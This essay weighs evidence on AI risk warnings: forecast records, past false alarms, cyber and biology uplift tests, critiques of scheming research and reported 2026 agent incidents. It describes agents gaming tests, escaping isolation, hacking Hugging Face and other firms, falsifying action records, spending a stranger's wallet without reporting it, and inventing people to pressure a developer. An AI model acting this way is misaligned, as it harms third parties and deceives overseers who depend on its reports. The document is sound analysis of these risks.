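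The project has changed its dates in both directions. It moved its forecasts later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of the scenario, then moved his median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

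An error of this size matters a great deal to anyone who planned for 2027, but less to someone who wants to know whether AI will transform research within a decade, since progress at 65% of the expected speed would still lead there. But the project has graded only the scenario's opening, in which companies build better agents and earn more money, and not the later parts, in which AI takes over research and a superintelligence kills nearly everyone.

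Forecasters on Metaculus have changed their minds more often. Since 2020 they have predicted when somebody will announce a "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass several quite different tests. The Decoder once reported a prediction of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the site's forecast in early 2020, but that month passed and the question stayed open. In July 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was May 2027, and it has moved in both directions since. A separate question covers the first "general" AI, which has to meet a higher standard.

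| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, by October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between July 2025 and June 2026, forecasters pushed their predicted date for weakly general AI back by more than 13 months. Only 11 months had passed, so they thought it was further away at the end than at the beginning. Over the following months they brought the date forward by more than nine months. A reader could have called the forecasts alarmist after seeing only the first change, or complacent after seeing only the second.

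The forecasters had made their uncertainty clear, though. In June 2026 they gave a 50% chance that the date would fall between November 2026 and March 2032, and the new median is well within that range. Good forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives. The size of the changes mainly shows that planners should use the whole range rather than the median.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has also graded its own predictions. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as successes, 13 as partial successes and 23 as failures, so 48% came fully true. Readers also need the probability given to each forecast to judge the report's calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A 48% success rate would be excellent if the report had given each prediction a 50% chance, but poor if it had presented them all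 as nearly certain.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that regulators waste effort on dangers that turn out to be imaginary. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen and Tickner examined how often this had happened in health and environmental policy.

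The definition was strict. It required that regulators had suspected a danger and taken measures against it, and that later evidence had given "high confidence" that the danger did not exist. A decision to do more research did not count as a measure. The phrase "high confidence" comes from a scale that climate scientists use, on which it means 67–95%.

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. For each one, they consulted scientific reviews by international bodies, then national ones if there were no recent international reviews, and then journal articles. About a third of the alleged false alarms turned out to be real dangers. In another third, scientists had not settled the matter. Most of the rest involved no regulation, had a second danger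 that the critics had ignored, or required a choice between two dangers. Only four cases met the definition:

- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest again.
- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came.
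- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the US required warning labels on the sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it does not do so in humans.
- **Food irradiation.** US regulators hesitated for years to approve the use of radiation to kill germs in food, despite evidence that the food was safe to eat.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced" and that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. Their count does not support so broad a conclusion. They found that four of 88 alleged false alarms met a strict test, and the 88 came mostly from a few critical books and articles. Measuring how often warnings prove false would require a complete list of warnings, or a random sample from one.

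Among the settled cases in the review, about 29 were real dangers and four were confirmed false alarms, so roughly one in eight was false. That ratio depends on a collection that critics had assembled to illustrate overreaction and on a definition that makes overreaction hard to prove.

Their comparison with ignored warnings has a similar flaw. The first volume of *Late lessons*, published in 2001, contained only cases in which people had ignored a warning. Its editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. Two hand-picked collections cannot show which mistake is more common or how often a correct warning led to timely action.

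The biggest limitation of Hansen and Tickner's count for judging AI risk reports is that it includes only false alarms on which regulators acted. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no such link, but vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell for a time. Hansen and Tickner leave this case out of their four false alarms because no government restricted the vaccine. An AI risk report does not restrict anybody either, so their count would also exclude one that warned of an imaginary danger.

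A warning can also be reasonable and turn out false. Hansen and Tickner argue that in 1976 nobody could have known whether swine flu would return. The virus resembled the one that killed 40–50 million people in 1918–1919, and until 1976 every new strain had led to a major epidemic. If officials warn of every danger that has a 10% chance of occurring, and estimate the chances correctly, about nine in ten of their warnings will look false afterwards. A fair assessment has to compare the probabilities they stated with the evidence they had, over many warnings.

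### Warnings that people acted on

Some warnings look false because people took them seriously. In the late 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meat, could form cancer-causing substances in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so US officials did not ban them. They required producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of these substances. Two critics later called the episode one of the "greatest unfounded health scares" of recent times, but Hansen and Tickner think officials managed the risk sensibly.

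The year 2000 computer bug is the most familiar example. Many programs stored years as two digits and could therefore treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years, and hundreds of billions of dollars, finding and repairing these programs. Some people feared that banking, power and transport would collapse on 1 January 2000, but this did not happen. Both the people who thought the danger was exaggerated and those who trusted the repairs had predicted this outcome, so it could not show which group was right.

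Engineers could test the warning about the year 2000 computer bug by setting a computer's clock forward and seeing whether an unrepaired program failed. They could also look for failures in programs that the repair teams had missed. If the teams missed ten of 1,000 faulty programs and six of those ten failed, the warning was correct about the defect, even if the 990 repaired programs ran without trouble. Sceptics often point to countries that spent little on repairs and also avoided disaster. Defenders of the warning reply that those countries relied less on computers or used software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. Both may be partly right, because a warning can be correct about the defect and wrong about the size of the damage, as when a program fails only by printing the wrong date on an invoice.

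Only about 40 million of 200 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine before officials suspended the programme, and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The American programme cannot explain why the disease stayed away from countries without one, so nobody can credit it with preventing the epidemic.

Warnings about AI will have the same problem. If companies strengthen their safeguards after a warning and no catastrophe follows, the warning may have been false, or the safeguards may have worked. It would be easier to tell which if someone wrote down beforehand what they expected to happen without the safeguards, then observed similar models that lack them.

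If defenders used this explanation for every danger that failed to appear, no uneventful year could count against their warnings. They have to name a measure that could plausibly have prevented the harm, which would be hard to do for the sixty years without an intelligence explosion that El Louadi points to.

### From capability to harm

The corn blight case shows that a forecast can correctly predict a hazard but misjudge the harm it will do. The US Department of Agriculture correctly expected the disease to return in 1971, but it did much less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed. Similarly, a forecaster could predict exactly when AI systems will find serious software flaws and still misjudge how much damage attackers will do, since that also depends on who gets access to the systems and how quickly defenders repair the flaws.

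The people in Epoch AI's survey did best on test scores and had mixed results on everything else. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised that rating too. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. These forecasts were about OpenAI's judgment of what its models make possible, which is closer to harm than a test score is, but OpenAI can raise a rating without anyone having been hurt.

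The forecasters made larger errors about the wider effects of AI than about test scores. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data about these wider effects.

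Resolved forecasts of serious harm from AI are much rarer. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one that an AI incident in 2025 would cause billions in damage or kill hundreds of people. The reviewer graded it "likely false". A single prediction is little evidence about forecasters in general, but it shows that a warning can give a date and a scale of harm clearly enough for others to check.

More often, the dangerous part of a forecast is still in the future. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades a widely read 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It rates three claims as on track and one as wrong, that freely available models would fall far behind. Two more, including human-level AI by 2027, are rated open. It is too early to judge the last two, an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 and superintelligence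 in the 2030s. The case for catastrophe depends on those two, while the claims that can be graded today are mostly about how the industry develops.

People can score forecasts of accidents when the technology is already in use and the accident leaves them able to learn from it. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1975 study of American nuclear power, the Rasmussen report, which put the yearly chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years later. If 50 reactors run for five years, yearly odds of 1 in 250 imply about one such accident, while odds of 1 in 25,000 imply a 1% chance of any. One accident was therefore strong evidence against the most reassuring end of the range. The study had left out human error, among other factors.

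Some of the tournament's own forecasts of harm can be checked in 2030. Participants predicted how many officially declared international health emergencies would each kill at least 10,000 people by then, and whether nuclear weapons would cause serious casualties. They also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that human-level AI exists, which the specialists put at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. The results will show whether people who forecast well a few years ahead can also forecast well over eight years, but they will not directly test anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

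Much of that estimate depends on questions other than how fast AI progresses, so even a perfect record of forecasting progress would not settle it. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by estimating a 30% chance that superhuman AI arrives by 2100 and about a 1.3% chance of extinction if it does. If recent progress persuaded her that superhuman AI was certain to arrive by then, her estimate of extinction would rise to about 1.3%, still less than half of the specialists' 3%. To reach 3%, she would also have to change her mind about what such a system would do and whether people could stop it.

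## What tests and incidents with existing AI systems show

Nobody can observe what a superhuman AI system would do or whether people could stop it, so researchers study existing systems. Capability tests measure what a model can do when instructed. Uplift trials compare what people achieve with and without a model. Propensity tests examine what a model tends to do when it could have acted otherwise. Evidence also comes from incidents, which happen outside simulations and can have real victims. Critics and defenders of early warnings often quote the same results, often accurately.

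### A simulated attack on a company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems.

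In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a rise on The Last Ones from three successes to six, or a larger one, would still occur nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally good. The first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

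A small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of steps would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish 60%. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the number of completed attacks.

The same arithmetic can favour defenders. If security staff had a 10% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, a model that finishes 60% of its attempts on an undefended network would finish only about 2%.

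The simulated networks had no security staff and lacked common defensive tools. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In July, AISI still described its simulations as lacking active defenders.

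Some observers thought the model's hacking abilities were overhyped because it seemed little better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that some of them had been judging from an earlier version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference, since both models scored near the maximum. Harder tests later showed a large gap.

AISI also tracks how long human experts take on the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure how far above the trends they are.

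At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues could still reassure readers that AI systems struggled with long operations. AISI's results have since removed much of that reassurance, but they don't show that an AI system could bring down a country's essential services. That would require attacking many networks while their owners defended them.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Bengio and colleagues cautioned that nobody knew how much AI's strong results on virology tests raised the real danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised laboratory trial that bears on this question. It involved 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic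 sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best available models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the result by how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

Sceptics can take this as evidence that high scores on written tests reveal little about how much AI helps people in practice. Other results support them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The people with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A group of subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with AI and 12% of the others would complete the core tasks. Forecasters have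 often underestimated AI's test scores, but this group overestimated its practical effect.

Defenders can answer that the trial was too small to detect even a considerable benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

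Some results also suggested that AI helped. The people with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and they finished about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Under the model, there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

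For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. At the internet group's success rate, 66 of 1,000 novices would succeed without AI. The estimate implies that about 87 would succeed with it, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 155. Both sides can quote the trial accurately. Sceptics can argue that nobody has shown a benefit and that a tenfold one is very unlikely, while defenders can argue that a benefit is likely and that the trial cannot rule out a doubling. The sceptics' result has the advantage that the researchers chose its measure beforehand, whereas they designed the pooled analysis because so few people had finished.

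Neither reading is strong evidence about today's models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because models and their users are both improving. But the models in the trial ran without the safety filters that companies add to detect dangerous requests, so a person using a filtered product might have received less help.

The trial also tested far less than a catastrophic attack would require. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. Someone planning an attack would have to do all of this and solve many other problems that the trial did not attempt to model. The trial can estimate only whether AI makes some of the early steps easier for a beginner.

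### Scheming models and signing apes

A model that can do something dangerous may still never do it unless a person asks. Many researchers therefore look for signs of "scheming", secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, which itself tests models for danger, criticised much of this research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025).

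They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Scientists and journalists were thrilled. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's best-known "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace's explanation, simpler than language, was that apes had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted.

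Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming also relies too much on striking anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it was blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website on the model's behalf.

Critics also complain that many experiments lack a proper comparison. In one study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. The researchers treated this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but a model that follows instructions would be expected to do the same.

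Their criticism applies to some of the evidence for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight. Summerfield and colleagues point out that such a model has received conflicting instructions, and that the story around them makes its choice look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert might be similarly inconsistent after reading that another was better, and nobody would call that an existential risk.

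Their last complaint is about language. Researchers write that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming", but a model can play many roles, and playing a harmful one convincingly does not show that it would cause harm outside that role.

Summerfield and colleagues say they want better research because the risk deserves to be taken seriously, and they give reasons why scheming could develop. For example, training often rewards something slightly different from what people want, and models learn from text that is full of human deception.

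Newer studies that count how often a behavior occurs partly address the complaint that the evidence is anecdotal. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The article gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This is better evidence than a single alarming transcript, although cheating in an exercise is not the same as secretly pursuing a long-term goal. The simplest explanation is that the models did whatever seemed likely to earn a pass.

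But a system can be dangerous even when its behavior has a simple explanation. If a model breaks into a company because it is trying too hard to finish a task, the company suffers the same loss as it would from a scheming model. The comparison with an actor has a similar weakness because, unlike an actor with a fake gun, an AI agent that is playing a role may have access to real computers.

A single example can also show that something is possible. One study, in which a model made an illegal share trade and then lied about it, described its result as an "existence proof" and made no claim about how often this would happen in practice. A risk report can include such a finding as long as it states that limitation.

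The criticism by Summerfield and colleagues is therefore much stronger against the claim that existing models have hidden goals of their own than against the claim that they sometimes break rules to finish a task.

### Models that can recognise tests

Tests are also less informative if models can tell when they are being tested. In one experiment, researchers showed models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test. The models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that this shows what the researchers called "evaluation awareness". A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors, and a model might likewise recognise records of tests without knowing when it is being tested itself.

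Recognising someone else's test is different from recognising one's own. But a model's awareness hardly matters for a safety test, because the results will mislead if the model's behaviour depends on features that tests have and ordinary use lacks.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests. By a standard rule of thumb, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in no more than 3 in 1,000 similar situations, or 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of the tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one, only the other 100 show how it ordinarily behaves, and the limit rises to 3 in 100, or 3%. Testers who don't know how many tests the model recognised can't tell which limit applies.

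Recognising a test can make a model's results look worse as well as better. A model that treats a scenario as fiction may act like a villain because the story seems to call for one, yet behave well in a real office. Neither critics nor defenders should therefore use test recognition to discount only the results they dislike. Settling the question requires evidence of behaviour outside tests, and a good deal of evidence about what AI agents do to real organisations appeared in 2026.

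### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them shared more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

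The attack began after the test's designers unintentionally gave many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for ways to cheat and, within hours, found how to produce the correct answer to any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the answer, so they spent days trying to fool this check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built such a check, so the cheat would have worked without these efforts.

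Hugging Face's investigators instead believed that the agents' motive was to find solutions to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR was probably better placed to judge because it had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, while Hugging Face reconstructed events from about 17,600 recovered actions. But METR's account depends on the agents' written reasoning, and researchers dispute how well such reasoning explains an agent's behaviour.

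In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither account contains any sign that they aimed for power or lasting independence. The attack is therefore weak evidence for the kind of hidden, long-term goal that features in stories of human extinction.

It is better evidence that agents can organise themselves in ways their developers did not plan. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments on the message board during its active periods, and others passed work on. Some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but would give the group information. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. The agents also joined the attack despite recognising that it went beyond their assigned tasks.

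They also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. Such falsification matters for larger dangers because investigators rely on those records to learn what an AI system did, and human supervisors may rely on them to notice problems.

METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, left much of the reading to AI agents that were "often-unreliable", and did not examine earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, though METR said it had identified every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR has since asked for much deeper access in future investigations, The Decoder reported, including permission to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Such access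 would help explain the causes of the agents' behaviour, which are harder to establish than the behaviour itself.

### Other incidents

Other companies soon disclosed their own incidents. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists them up to 23 October. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar attack in August, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

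These cases are not fully independent. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, ran the tests at both Meta and Google. Irregular said that the Meta attack involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Several companies' models did take harmful actions when they got the chance, but they all got the chance partly because of a shared weakness in testing.

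The overall incident rate in Anthropic's review can also be misleading. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but a model can hack an outside organisation only if the test gives it a way to reach one. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the runs did. If only 300 did, the rate among those runs would be one in 100.

The incidents disclosed later were more varied, and some had nothing to do with hacking tests:

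- **Public data.** OpenAI's models broke into live systems after someone had asked them to look up public information, and copied records that were not public, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*.
- **A stranger's wallet.** In another case that Kovacs describes, an OpenAI model had no funds for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet. It did not mention this in its report.
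- **A false police tip.** In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 told Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police website marked the tip as spam.
- **Fake identities.** During a test by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a real software developer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic said that the model was very hard to turn away from the attack, even after it received the information that it was dealing with real people.

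The first two cases weaken the argument that models attack real systems only because testers told them to hack something. The last case weakens the argument that they do so only because they mistake the real world for a simulation, although a model may also treat a correction of that mistake as part of the exercise. Summerfield and colleagues' advice still applies to the wallet. An omission from a model's report is not enough to tell whether the model was hiding something or simply left it out.

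Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had entered a health statistics website in June, and complained that the company took too long to reveal it. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The state alleges in its complaint that the company told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 cases. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. No court has tested these allegations, and IBTimes UK notes that the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

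People sometimes blame AI for failures without evidence. When technical failures hit Microsoft, an American airline, a bank and the US aviation authority in November, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary causes, including a software bug and a router installation. A count of AI incidents is useful only if someone has established that AI caused each one.

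### Careless testing or dangerous behaviour?

Critics have good reasons not to treat the attack on Hugging Face as a preview of catastrophe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and the isolation around them failed. The damage was also limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and reported no effect on other customers' public models or data.

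Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, gives the strongest version of this explanation in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Yet he considers the danger serious and expects such incidents to become more frequent and broader without better safeguards.

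Defenders emphasise that the agents attacked a real company that had not agreed to take part in a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented". The agents ran code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one and exposed some private data. The attack also shows that AI agents can break into a working company's systems, where real people may notice them, which AISI's simulations could not show. Hugging Face did notice the intrusion, and disclosed it before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

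The agents were able to reach Hugging Face because they were poorly isolated, and they attacked it once they could because they tend to break rules. Their operators should have isolated them better, but people who might be exposed to the agents will still want to know about that tendency.

Whether security lapses or the models' tendencies matter more depends on how capable the systems are. Better isolation could prevent most of the incidents with existing systems, whatever the models tend to do. The models' tendencies would matter more in much more capable systems, because isolation might fail even when people are careful. Critics who blame security lapses also need to explain why companies would become reliably careful, since several leading developers made such mistakes within months of one another.

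OpenAI's record since July supports both hope and concern, because its ability to detect such behaviour has improved far more than its ability to stop it. OpenAI noticed unusual activity linked to the attack on 19 July, about six days after the last actions that Hugging Face recovered. It then strengthened its security. According to California's complaint, another agent escaped its isolated environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but no automatic system stopped the training run, which continued for two hours before people intervened.

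Researchers could resolve some of the dispute about reduced safeguards by giving the same models the same impossible tasks in an environment isolated from the outside world, with safeguards on in half the runs and off in the other half. If attacks almost disappeared with safeguards on, that would support the critics' explanation. If they remained common, defenders could argue that the danger extends to models that companies sell to the public.

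### Steps that nobody has observed

Sienicki and Sienicki list further conditions that would matter for an AI system to cause an existential catastrophe on its own, including autonomy, access to the outside world, strategic competence and persistence (the ability to keep operating). The incidents of 2026 provide evidence of some of these conditions on a small scale, but they do not show that the same systems could sustain them against determined opposition. The table compares the closest events so far with what would still have to happen.

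| Step towards a catastrophe | Closest event so far | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|
| A system acts without permission | Agents attacked Hugging Face and other organisations | A system that secretly pursues a harmful goal for months, across many tasks |
| It defeats strong defences | Agents entered a working company's systems | Repeated success against alert, well-prepared defenders |
| It persists and spreads | About 1,200 agents cooperated for several days | Agents that keep running and spreading while people try to remove them |
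| People fail to stop it | OpenAI took days to notice one attack and hours to end a later escape | Failure of a determined, well-resourced effort to shut a system down |
| It causes mass harm | Data breaches, misuse of accounts and similar damage | Mass deaths or the breakdown of a society's basic functions |
| Humanity cannot recover | No comparable event | A permanent loss of the ability to recover |

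Evidence for one row of the table is only weak evidence for the next. For example, a system might break rules often and still be easy to shut down. The table describes only one route to catastrophe. If a person used AI to make a biological weapon, a test for scheming would not detect the danger, because the model could be following every instruction it received. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a gradual route, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they eventually can't take them back. Hacking tests and accident records would probably not detect this.

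A simple formula describes the problem of control: G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). The first term stands for what AI systems can do at a given time, and the second for people's ability to monitor and restrain them. If AI's abilities grow faster than people's ability to control it, the gap G widens. Nobody has a common scale for measuring the two, so the formula cannot produce a probability, and a widening gap does not prove that control has become inadequate. The formula does help to sort the evidence, since AISI's simulations are mostly about what AI can do, and OpenAI's delays in July and September are mostly about people's ability to control it.

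In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was predicting what agents could do, so he could still be right if no such attack has happened by September 2027. To test the prediction, researchers would have to see whether agents can spread through an isolated copy of a large network while skilled defenders try to remove them. AISI has said that it is adding active defences to its simulations, which would be a start.

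## What it costs to warn too early or too late

If people act on a warning and the danger never arrives, they have given it attention and money, and may have accepted restrictions they did not need. If the warning comes too late, they suffer harm they could have reduced. Better evidence makes both mistakes less likely, but until people have it, they must decide which mistake they would rather risk.

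### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Even a warning that restricts nobody takes up attention that could go to other problems. Lennard (2026) accused technology executives of profiting from the distraction in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article in The Intercept. She was writing on 14 September 2026, days after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had called for slower AI development. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and support for keeping AI out of classrooms were growing across party lines. Whatever the executives believe, she argued, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with harms that people already know about.

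Lennard claims that the warnings distract people and that they serve the industry. Neither claim shows whether the danger is real, since an executive can promote a true warning for selfish reasons. Her own account also gives some reason to doubt how well the distraction works. Executives signed a public statement about extinction in 2023, and three years later the opposition to AI that she describes was still growing. It might have grown faster without the warnings, but nobody can observe that.

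In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such warnings affect individual readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across subjects.

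Across the studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. Headlines about existential threats raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The only sign of such a drop was in the second study, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

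The third and largest study found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

These results count against the simplest version of the charge, in which someone who starts worrying about extinction stops worrying about fraud. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because a person can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a legislature with time for only one bill has to choose. Reading five headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism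 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as if it were human, says the experiments leave open how institutions set their agendas and where funding, expertise and regulators' attention go.

Evidence about institutions is harder to interpret. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, identify four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction:

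- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

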